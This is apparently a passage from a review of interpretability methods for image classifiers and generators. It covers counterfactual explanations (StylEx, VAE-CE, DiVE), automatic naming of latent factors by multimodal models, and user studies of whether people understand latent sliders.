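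Research on classifiers uses similar conditions and also requires the classifier's decision to change. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) calls a counterfactual valid if it meets this requirement, sparse if it changes few attributes, and proximal if it looks similar to the original. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees is sparse but not proximal. Because one decision can have several explanations, *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) also asks for a diverse set of counterfactuals, each describing a change that the person concerned could feasibly make.

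The three methods below all explain a classifier's decision and use a generator as a tool for doing so.

### Finding the coordinates that flip a decision

A photograph of a cat and one of a dog differ in so many ways that comparing them doesn't explain why a classifier labelled the first one "cat". In *Explaining in Style*, Lang and colleagues (2021) wanted pairs of images that differ in one recognisable attribute, such as pupil size. Their system, StylEx, builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN whose layers take "style" coordinates. Earlier research had found that one such coordinate often controls a single attribute.

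StylEx uses the classifier to train its generator. The generator receives the classifier's output for the original image along with the encoder's coordinates, and a loss term penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and the reconstruction. Without these additions, a generator trained on retinal scans produced only healthy retinas, so no change to its coordinates could have shown a sign of disease.

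To find the coordinates that push images towards "dog", a search starts with images that the classifier labels as something else. It raises and lowers every style coordinate in each image and records how the score for "dog" changes. It adds the coordinate with the largest average effect to a list, sets aside the images that this coordinate changes enough, and repeats the procedure on the rest. This keeps the list from filling with coordinates that all affect the same images.

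A classifier's decision on a single image can be explained by showing the listed coordinates with the largest individual effects, or by adding changes one at a time until the decision flips. For one diseased leaf, three changes had small effects individually but together made the classifier classify it as healthy.

In a user study, participants watched two animations of the same coordinate changing in different images, then chose which of two further animations showed that coordinate. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Lang and colleagues compared StylEx with an earlier method that picks style coordinates by how much they differ between labelled groups. Separately, they measured how often changing up to ten coordinates flipped the classifier's decision on 1,000 images.

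| Classifier | Correct choices, StylEx | Correct choices, earlier method | Decisions flipped, StylEx | Decisions flipped, generator trained without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96% | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Perceived age | 98% | 85% | 94% | 93% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 92% | 91% | 91% | 58% |
| Cats or dogs | 93% | 65% | 25% | 16% |
| Wild cat species | not tested | not tested | 67% | 19% |
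| Retinal disease | not tested | not tested | 100% | 0% |

On faces, a generator trained without the classifier did about as well as one trained with it, so including the classifier matters mainly when a decision depends on details that an ordinary GAN leaves out. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that flipping 94 per cent of the cat-or-dog decisions took 40 coordinates, which is a lot for a person to look through.

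### Changing one concept at a time

*VAE-CE* (Poels and Menkovski, 2021) explains why an image belongs to one class rather than another by changing it step by step into a member of the other class. Its VAE encodes class information in one set of coordinates and everything else in a second set, which stays fixed during an explanation.

To tie each class coordinate to one concept, the method first trains a change discriminator, a network that takes two images and estimates the probability that they differ in exactly one concept. Its training pairs differ in one concept, in none or in several. The VAE then decodes pairs of coordinate lists that differ in a single entry, and its loss rises if the change discriminator gives the decoded images a low probability. A second discriminator checks that the images look real, because the VAE could otherwise learn to produce strange images that the change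 discriminator wrongly gives a high probability.

An explanation starts by picking a typical example of the other class that needs few changes, then searches for the best sequence of steps. A step that changes k coordinates costs

[½(1 − R) + (1 − C)] × k,

where C is the change discriminator's output and R is the estimated probability that the new image is real. Suppose two coordinates share one line of a drawing. Changing both at once, with C at 0.9 and R at 0.8, costs 0.4. Changing them separately, with C at 0.5 and R unchanged, costs 0.6 per step, or 1.2 in total. The cheapest path therefore changes them together, and the viewer sees one line appear.

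Poels and Menkovski tested this on artificial images in which combinations of eight possible lines define ten classes. They scored each sequence by its distance from the closest true sequence that changes one line at a time, so lower is better. The full method scored 19.92. With the same VAE, changing one coordinate at a time in an arbitrary order scored 21.78, and changing all coordinates gradually together scored 28.96, so most of the improvement comes from changing coordinates one at a time. The best of the other VAEs scored 23.24 with the same path search.

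The steps were noisier on handwritten digits, particularly from 0 to 4, though the other methods changed several lines at once. The method is also limited to a few coordinates, because changing n of them means searching 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ possible steps, which is 6,305 for eight coordinates and about 3.5 billion for 20.

### Looking for several different changes

Adding a smile to an image of a face is the easiest way to make a classifier detect one. Rodríguez and colleagues call this a trivial explanation because it doesn't show whether the classifier also relies on something it shouldn't, such as hair colour. Their method, DiVE, searches for several changes at once and tries to avoid trivial ones.

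DiVE trains a β-TCVAE, then freezes it and searches for a set of changes ε₁, …, εₙ to an image's coordinates. The loss for each change has one part that falls as the classifier gives the desired answer and another,

‖x − x̃ᵢ‖₁ + γ‖εᵢ‖₁,

that keeps the new image x̃ᵢ close to the original x and the number of changed coordinates small. A further term penalises changes that point in similar directions. To avoid trivial explanations, one version measures how strongly each coordinate influences the classifier and leaves the most influential ones alone. Another sorts coordinates into groups that influence the classifier together and looks for one explanation in each group.

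Rodríguez and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that labels celebrity faces as young or not young. A separate network, based on a face-recognition model, detected which attributes had changed. A counterfactual counted as non-trivial if it misled the classifier but not this second network. They compared the method with two earlier ones, Progressive Exaggeration and xGEM+.

| Method | Average number of attributes changed | Non-trivial |
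|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 3.74 | 5% |
| xGEM+ | 6.92 | 19% |
| xGEM+ with a β-TCVAE | 6.70 | 35% |
| DiVE | 4.81 | 44% |
| DiVE with grouped coordinates | 4.58 | 51% |

Using a β-TCVAE in xGEM+ almost doubled its share of non-trivial explanations but barely reduced the number of attributes that changed. Even the best version of DiVE changed more than four attributes per explanation. Some attribute labels overlap, as lipstick and gender do, so this count may overstate the number of separate factors, but the explanations are still far from changing one factor at a time.

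DiVE also revealed only part of a known bias. The researchers trained a smile classifier on smiling men and unsmiling women. The classifier's measured bias implied that 75 per cent of the counterfactuals that added a smile should have changed the person's apparent gender. Only 22 per cent of DiVE's did, compared with 12 per cent of Progressive Exaggeration's and 29 per cent of xGEM+'s.

### From a classifier's decision to a generated output

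Parts of all three methods would work on generated outputs. If a measured property, such as heart size, replaces the classifier's score, the StylEx search will list the coordinates that control that property. The change discriminator needs no adjustment, since it only compares two images. The search for a sequence of steps could connect two generated images. Favoring dissimilar changes, as DiVE does, could help find several coordinates that affect the same property.

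StylEx uses a classifier to train its generator, and VAE-CE and DiVE each train a new VAE, so none of them can explain why a different generator, such as Stable Diffusion, produced a particular picture. Explaining that requires changing the coordinates of the generator that made the picture.

Generated outputs also have no natural threshold for how large a change must be. A classifier's decision flips at some point, but nothing marks the point at which a generated heart stops being large, so the person asking has to choose an alternative. What counts as a trivial explanation also differs. Lowering the size coordinate would be a good way to explain why a heart is large, provided that nothing else in the picture changes.

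### How a coordinate gets its name

"Coordinate 7 was high" means nothing to most people, so an explanation in words also needs a name for what changed. Often a person names the factor after looking at a few traversals. In a second part of the StylEx study, participants did this in one to four words and usually agreed on a word. Another method is to run attribute classifiers on both ends of a traversal and choose the attribute whose score changes most, but the true name may be missing from the classifiers' labels.

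A text prompt can also name the factor before the output is changed. *Language-Guided Trajectory Traversal in Disentangled Stable Diffusion Latent Space* (2025) uses a description, such as the name of a disease, to find a path through Stable Diffusion's latent coordinates along which the described attribute grows stronger in a medical image. This approach still needs evidence that the path changes only the named attribute, and the paper supports this with a qualitative evaluation.

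Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can name factors without choosing from a fixed list. In *Explaining Latent Representations of Generative Models with Large Multimodal Models*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE on each of three datasets (handwritten digits, dSprites and Shapes3D). Each of these nine models had six coordinates, and varying one coordinate at a time gave 54 traversals of 11 images each. The researchers then asked GPT-4-vision, Bard, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP to describe what changed in each traversal.

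Two people wrote two descriptions of every traversal, and four standard scores measured how closely the models' answers matched them. GPT-4-vision scored highest in all nine comparisons on METEOR, which measures matching words, though its lead was only 0.001 in one. It scored highest in only four of the nine on BLEU, which counts matching sequences of words.

These scores are weak evidence that a name is right. InstructBLIP often repeated the instructions instead of answering, yet its BERTScore, which compares meanings using another language model, was between 0.836 and 0.849. GPT-4-vision's was between 0.858 and 0.875, so failing to answer lowered this score very little.

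Some traversals have no clear pattern. To detect these, Zhu, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4-vision for several descriptions of each traversal and averaged the similarity between every pair. If the average was below 0.7434, the system returned "no clear explanation". Otherwise it returned the description most similar to the rest. Judging from the reported accuracy figures, people saw a clear pattern in 49 traversals and none in five. The threshold rejected all five unclear traversals and wrongly rejected three of the clear ones. But the researchers had chosen the threshold on the same traversals, and five unclear ones are too few to show how well it would work elsewhere.

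Answers can be consistent but wrong. For a coordinate that changed the orientation of a wall, GPT-4-vision's answers were consistent enough to pass the threshold but identified the factor as background colour. The model tended to report colour changes and miss changes in size, position and orientation.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues observed that GPT-4-vision typically named only one factor when a coordinate mixed several, and that its answers agreed more when the factors were better separated. These observations come from examples, and the scores don't show the same pattern. On Shapes3D, GPT-4-vision's METEOR score was higher for the ordinary VAE (0.370) than for the β-TCVAE (0.293), which is designed to separate factors better. A one-factor description of a mixed coordinate can score well if the human descriptions mention the same factor.

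### Later systems for automatic naming

Two of the same researchers later addressed this problem by showing the language model more than one traversal. In *LatentExplainer*, Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2024) vary the same coordinate in two rows of images and set another coordinate differently in each row. They tell the model in the prompt that both rows show the same pattern of change. This should rule out a name that fits only the first row because of something particular to that row's starting image.

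With GPT-4o and a β-TCVAE trained on dSprites, this raised ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with human descriptions, from 16 to 37 out of 100. Most of the gain came from the added prompt, since the score without it was 19. However, the prompt assumes the coordinates are disentangled. If a coordinate changes both size and position, telling the model to look for a single shared pattern may lead it to mention only one. The people who wrote the reference descriptions saw the same prompt, so the score can't be used to detect this omission.

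More recent systems name directions in large image generators. *SliderSpace* (2025) finds 64 directions for a concept in a diffusion model in under two hours on one graphics processor, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels them. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, trained such directions, which they call sliders, on the image generator FLUX.1. They kept ten sliders in each of four domains, including faces and art, and named all 40 automatically:

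1. A language model proposed 867 candidate labels across the four domains.
2. For each slider, the researchers generated images from five random seeds with every other slider at zero. A pretrained network then measured how well each image matched each label.
3. A label's score was its average match in the top quarter of the slider's range minus its average match in the bottom quarter, with negative results set to zero. Seeds for which the slider changed the image more had more weight.
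4. An assignment procedure chose labels so that no two sliders in a domain had the same one. A language model then condensed each slider's five leading candidates into a short name, with instructions to keep names distinct in meaning.

Requiring each slider to have a distinct name can hide overlap between sliders. The leading candidate names for one face slider were "Earrings", "Female Presenting" and "Feminine", in that order, and its final name was "Feminine". For another, they were "Female Presenting", "Feminine" and "Earrings", and its final name was "Earrings". The shared candidates suggest that both sliders change jewellery and apparent gender together, but each final name covers only one of the two. A reader who sees a face explained by a high "Earrings" value would not expect that slider to change apparent gender as well.

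### Testing whether a name is complete

A fluent name can accurately describe the most obvious change but omit the others. Repeating the question doesn't help, because a language model may give the same incomplete answer every time. People can also give incomplete names. Participants in the StylEx study described the single most prominent change, so they could have named a coordinate "glasses" even if it also aged the face.

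The matching task in that study doesn't rule this out either. If every animation of a coordinate adds glasses and ages the face, participants can still recognise it easily. The task shows that a coordinate has a consistent, distinctive effect. It doesn't test whether a name would have told participants what to expect, because they saw examples of the change but no name.

In a stricter test, people see only the name and a new starting image, and must predict the traversal. Suppose the name is "size" and the choices are one row in which the heart grows and another in which its colour changes. People will choose the first row even if the heart also moves to the right as it grows. The choices therefore need to include a row that closely resembles the real traversal. For dSprites, the program that drew the data can supply a row in which only the size changes. If the real coordinate also moves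 the heart, people who rely on the name will choose the program's row and get the answer wrong. The namer must not have seen the starting images, since a coordinate's effect can depend on the starting image.

No program can draw the near miss for photographs, but it is possible to measure the attributes that the factor's name leaves out. Attribute classifiers can compare the two ends of a traversal, as Rodríguez and colleagues did to count changed attributes, but these classifiers will miss any property that has no label. A change discriminator could flag a second change without identifying it, but it needs training pairs that differ in exactly one concept. Both checks examine only the output, so they can miss concept leakage that doesn't visibly affect the images tested.

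Researchers can test the naming system on coordinates they have mixed on purpose. If a generator has one coordinate for size and one for position, raising both in equal steps produces a traversal with two known changes. A system that labels this traversal "size" will probably miss accidental mixtures too, even if its other descriptions closely match those written by people. A system that reports both changes can give the coordinate a longer but more accurate name, such as "larger and further right".

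## Whether people understand the factors

An accurate name for a coordinate is useful only if it lets people predict or control the generator's output. Disentanglement scores can't establish this, because computing them involves no people. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) turned the coordinates into sliders and measured how well people could use them to make a generator produce a particular output.

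### Matching a target with sliders

In this task, a program picks two lists of latent coordinates, z and z′, and shows the picture g(z) next to the target g(z′). The participant changes the first picture using one slider per coordinate, and a percentage shows how closely it matches the target. Because the generator also produced the target, a perfect match always exists.

For dSprites, the agreement is

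1 − Σ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ÷ Σ(xᵢ + x′ᵢ),

and 90 per cent is enough. If both pictures show a shape of 100 white pixels, the shapes must share at least 90 of them. Participants can skip a target after trying for 30 seconds.

Suppose the first picture shows a small heart on the left and the target shows a large heart on the right. If one slider controls size and another controls horizontal position, a person can match the target by moving just those two. But if every slider changes size, position and outline together, correcting one also changes the others.

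Ross and colleagues compared three generators with five coordinates each. One was an ordinary autoencoder, whose training does nothing to separate factors. The others were a VAE and a generator that takes the true factor values as input. They used two datasets, dSprites and Sinelines. Each Sinelines example is an artificial curve made by adding a wave to a straight line, and the factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase.

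Ninety crowd workers took part, but only 30 used the sliders, 15 for each dataset. The other 60 did a simpler task, which appears in the last column of the table. Participants rated the difficulty of the slider task from 1 to 7.

| Data | Generator | DCI disentanglement | Mutual information gap | Targets matched | Difficulty | Correct guesses from examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 | 61% |
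| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 | 76% |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 | 75% |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 | 81% |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 | 67% |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 | 65% |

People matched more targets when the DCI score was higher, but even with the true factors they missed a quarter of the dSprites targets. The two VAEs have the same DCI score, yet participants found the one for curves much easier. It had separate coordinates for slope and height, so people could at least set those two correctly. In the dSprites VAE, two coordinates each moved the shape diagonally. One of three further participants who thought aloud recognised the diagonal movement but still had to experiment with it. An average score doesn't show which factors a model mixes, and some mixtures seem harder for people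 than others.

Scores can also be much too favourable. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) describes an attempt to reproduce the original β-VAE results on dSprites. The models scored almost perfectly on the β-VAE paper's image-pair test, but when the researchers looked at the latent traversals, they generally found only two of the five coordinates well learned, and even those might have been entangled.

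### Guessing a coordinate from static examples

The simpler task was closer to how research papers usually present coordinates. Participants saw one output and guessed whether a particular coordinate was low, medium or high. Some compared the output with latent traversals of that coordinate, and others with groups of example outputs in which it was low, medium or high. Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

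This task didn't distinguish between the models. On the curves, people who saw groups of examples did best with the autoencoder, the model people understood least with sliders. They could choose the group that looked most like the output without working out what the coordinate did, which one participant called "blind trust". The curves within each of the autoencoder's low and high groups were sometimes very similar, which made matching easy.

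Some questions based on the true factors were almost impossible to answer, and for rotation, about 33 per cent of answers were correct. A low rotation was just above 0 degrees and a high one just below 360, so the two looked nearly the same. A medium rotation was about 180 degrees, which looks the same as 0 for an ellipse or a square, so for those shapes all three answers fitted the picture about equally well. Wave phase caused the same difficulty, and a change in frequency was hard to see when the wave was almost flat.

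The low rate for rotation was therefore due to the question. A person with a slider can watch the shape turn and doesn't have to decide whether a still picture shows 10 degrees or 350.

The layout of the pictures also made a difference. In traversals, people struggled with horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of pictures, but got vertical position almost entirely right. On dSprites with the true factors, they were right 60 per cent of the time with traversals and 75 per cent with groups of examples. So when a person can't name a coordinate from a traversal, the format may be the problem rather than the coordinate.

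### Handwritten digits and the names people chose

Unlike disentanglement scores, the slider task needs no true factors, so Ross and colleagues could also use it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They recruited another 105 crowd workers, 15 for each of seven models, and gave each person seven targets.

One model, which the researchers call semi-supervised, was a β-TCVAE that learned from digit labels as well as images. It had buttons for choosing the digit and sliders for the handwriting.

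| Model | Sliders | Targets matched | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 38% | 5.6 |
| VAE | 5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 51% | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 62% | 5.0 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 5 | 73% | 3.4 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 35% | 5.3 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 10 | 71% | 4.4 |

The digit buttons gave the semi-supervised model an advantage, because people could select a 7 directly instead of searching for slider positions that draw one, as they had to with the autoencoder. The result therefore supports labelling an important factor. The ordinary β-TCVAE is better evidence on whether separating factors without labels helps, and its lead over the autoencoder was smaller.

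Ten students also worked with the autoencoder and both kinds of β-TCVAE while thinking aloud, five of them with five sliders and five with ten. They could write a name next to each control. These are some of the names from the five-slider group:

| Model and control | Names |
|---|---|
| Semi-supervised, digit buttons | "number", "Digit", "Class", "digit" |
| Semi-supervised, slider 2 | "ccw", "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate", "skew rotate cw/ccw" |
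| Semi-supervised, slider 1 | "up", "Widthish", "paint white", "rotate cw, change focus" |
| β-TCVAE, slider 5 | "ccw", "6-7", "7-6?" |
| Autoencoder, slider 2 | "thickness" |

All five people described slider 2 of the semi-supervised model as some kind of rotation or skew ("ccw" presumably means counterclockwise), but they disagreed about slider 1 of the same model. Names like "6-7" for the β-TCVAE suggest that the slider turned one digit into another, and so that the model had not separated handwriting from the digit itself. Four of the autoencoder's five sliders received one name each, and the fifth received none. The researchers judged for themselves which names agreed and gave no statistic for agreement.

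When the students understood the sliders, they knew which one to move and in which direction. With the autoencoder, they often moved one slider at a time and stopped when the percentage no longer rose. One student found this less demanding because they could hold a conversation at the same time.

Students rated whether they understood what many of the sliders meant. In the five-slider group, the semi-supervised model averaged 3.6 out of 5 and the autoencoder averaged 1.4. With ten sliders, the semi-supervised model's average fell to 2.4. Some of its ten sliders hardly changed the picture, and students gave them names like "ignore" and "nothing", so they had fewer than ten effects to learn.

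### Limits of the slider task

Each completion rate comes from only 15 people. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, and at the usual 5 per cent level about 22 would appear significant by chance, so they set a stricter threshold of 0.00011. On both dSprites and Sinelines, the difference in completion rate between the autoencoder and the true factors meets this threshold, but the VAE's differences from those two do not. On the digits, the difference in completion rate between the autoencoder and the semi-supervised model misses it, with a p-value of 0.0006, although the difference in their total error during each attempt meets it. Because the threshold is so strict, the differences that miss it could still be real.

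The digit results exclude everyone who matched none of the seven targets. This left 88 per cent of the people who tried the semi-supervised model with ten sliders, but only 42 per cent of those who tried the autoencoder with ten. Counting the excluded people as failing every target would lower the completion rates from 71 and 35 per cent to about 62 and 15 per cent, so the exclusions probably made the difference between these models look smaller than it was. However, some participants hadn't realised they could use the digit buttons, so some failures may be due to the instructions.

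Eight of the ten students complained that the percentage didn't match how similar the digits looked. For digits, the percentage was the number of pixels that were white in both pictures divided by the number that were white in either. If a vertical stroke three pixels wide moves one pixel sideways, the old and new strokes share two of the four columns they cover, so the agreement is only 50 per cent. Two digits that look almost the same could therefore fall well short of the 75 per cent target.

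Models may also differ in how varied their outputs are. A generator that draws only similar digits makes the task easier, because any starting picture is already fairly close to the target. The β-TCVAE rebuilt test images less accurately than the autoencoder, which suggests a narrower range of outputs. A narrower range can't explain all the results, since the semi-supervised model rebuilt images more accurately than the ordinary β-TCVAE, yet people did better with it. On Sinelines, the generator with the true factors also had the highest completion rate, though it could reproduce every curve exactly.

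The task uses simple pictures and at most ten continuous coordinates, far fewer than the thousands of units in a sparse autoencoder. It also measures how well people can control the output, and a person can match a target without being able to explain why the original output looked as it did.

### Sliders for realistic images

Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) tried a similar task in *GANSlider*, using realistic faces from StyleGAN2. Their sliders moved along unnamed directions that GANSpace had found with PCA. Each of the 138 participants worked with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and then 10 sliders. The researchers removed the percentage because some people in the earlier study had relied on it without paying attention to the sliders.

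Each extra slider increased the number of actions by an estimated 19 per cent and reduced the odds of a better interpretability rating by an estimated 34 per cent. At that rate, going from one slider to five reduces the odds by about 81 per cent. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders, though they expect people to cope with more if the sliders are easier to interpret. Everyone started with one slider and finished with ten, so tiredness may have contributed to the lower ratings, while practice would have raised them.

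In half the tasks, each slider had a strip of five preview pictures, much like a latent traversal that updates as the person works. With ordinary sliders, people tended to first move away from the target, apparently to find out what each slider did. With previews, they moved sliders past the correct value less often, and the number of actions stopped growing after about four sliders. But the previews didn't significantly improve accuracy, speed or the interpretability ratings. When asked how to improve the sliders, 35 per cent of the 78 people who answered wanted labels.

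*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested another way to choose the directions. It divides StyleGAN2's latent space into neighbourhoods and runs PCA separately in each, because a direction can have different effects in different places. A user picks a neighbourhood from a map, then explores it with grids of pictures. Fifteen students used this system and the earlier sliders to reproduce pictures of wild animals, with eight directions in each system.

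The students matched the targets about equally well with both systems, but needed more actions and more time with the new one. They found both systems "slightly opaque" about which visual features each control changed. Several said controls were harder to interpret when they affected more than one feature, and some suggested adding labels.

These remarks are direct evidence that mixed factors confuse people, though they come from a few students answering an open question. Li and colleagues don't report statistical tests of the comparison. The two systems differ in layout as well as directions, so the study can't show whether local directions are easier to understand.

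In other slider studies, people made different kinds of judgement. In *GANravel* (2023), participants separated mixed directions in a GAN themselves and rated their own success. *CompSlider* (2025) reports that people preferred its results to an earlier method's by up to 54.66 per cent to 34.16 per cent, with sliders for vector style and scene complexity. For *SliderSpace*, crowd workers compared grids of generated pictures for diversity, usefulness and creativity, but people can prefer a picture without knowing which factor a slider controls.

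### Sparse-autoencoder units

No preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a user study of whether people understand sparse-autoencoder units in an image generator. Researchers use indirect measures instead. For example, He and colleagues treat low reconstruction error and sparse activity as signs of interpretability for their diffusion model. Neither measure tests whether a person could say what a unit does.

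The closest studies with human participants concern models that analyse images or text. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at pictures illustrating units from image-analysis networks and judged whether each unit was interpretable, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes two-hour sessions in which participants explored units to understand a text classifier's predictions and mistakes. Neither study tests whether people can predict how changing a unit will alter a generated picture.

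*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares units with concepts that people have labelled, so it needs no new user study. It also uses pairs of artificial images that differ in one attribute to check whether the matching units respond. Its tests on the image-analysis networks CLIP and DINOv2 favour moderately sized dictionaries, since larger ones can respond less well to the intended attribute. Similar pairs could help researchers choose units in a generator, but people would still have to use those units before anyone could tell whether they understood them.

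### Counterfactuals against a simple set of examples

Explanations of a classifier's decisions have had a stricter test with people. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, created pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. They differ mainly in one pair of legs, which is moved inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. The researchers also made colour and block shape vary with the type of animal, so the classifier learned to use them. Background colour and posture did not vary with the type of animal.

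Each participant saw one kind of explanation:

- **Counterfactuals** were rows of pictures in which an invertible network gradually changed an animal so that the classifier's output shifted from one type to the other.
- **Concepts** were groups of example pictures with highlighted regions, based on patterns that a program had found in the classifier's activations.
- **Sorted examples**, the baseline, were 50 ordinary pictures in five columns, arranged by how strongly the classifier favoured each animal.

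Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The researchers analysed responses from 192 of the 240 people who completed the study, excluding those whose written answers were copied or showed serious misunderstanding. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Attribute | Relevant to the classifier | Counterfactuals | Sorted examples | Concepts |
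|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | yes | 100 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Colour | yes | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | yes | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background | no | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
| Posture | no | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |
| Average | | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than sorted examples. They helped people notice the importance of leg position and colour, but also made them more likely to believe that the background mattered. The researchers had not planned these single-attribute comparisons in advance, so the comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall result.

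The mistake about the background came from a small side effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the counterfactuals changed leg position by an average of 0.662 and the background by only 0.045. Still, 21 people mentioned seeing the background change, and 12 of them concluded that it was relevant. A generator's counterfactual output could mislead people in the same way if changing the size coordinate also slightly darkened the background.

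With concepts, participants did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Colour and block shape occupy the same part of the picture, so highlighting a region can't show which one matters. Relevance scores on pixels can't separate size from shape for a similar reason. Many participants also expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. The result applies only to this way of finding and displaying concepts, and separate sliders for colour and shape might have worked better.

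It would also be useful to sort a generator's ordinary outputs by one coordinate's value and test whether latent traversals help people more than these sorted examples. StylEx's participants had to recognise a coordinate's effect in new images, but the study had no group that saw only sorted examples. On dSprites, Ross and colleagues found that participants guessed correctly more often with groups of examples than with traversals for all three generators, so a traversal isn't always the better explanation.

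### Comparisons with brain recordings

In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) found that single neurons in a part of the macaque brain that processes faces closely matched factors that a β-VAE model of faces had learned, such as age and gender. The match was closer than for the other models they tested.

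In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, Soulos and Isik (2024) trained a model to separate properties such as rotation, lighting and hairstyle without labels. They found that its coordinates predicted people's brain activity, measured with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Human raters could interpret most of the coordinates.

The ratings are more relevant to explanation than the brain data, because a neuron can respond to a property that the person or animal can't describe. A coordinate that matches a neuron might still have a misleading name, or also change other things in the generated face. To find out whether people understand an explanation that uses the coordinate, researchers have to ask them to do something with the explanation, such as predicting how the face will change.
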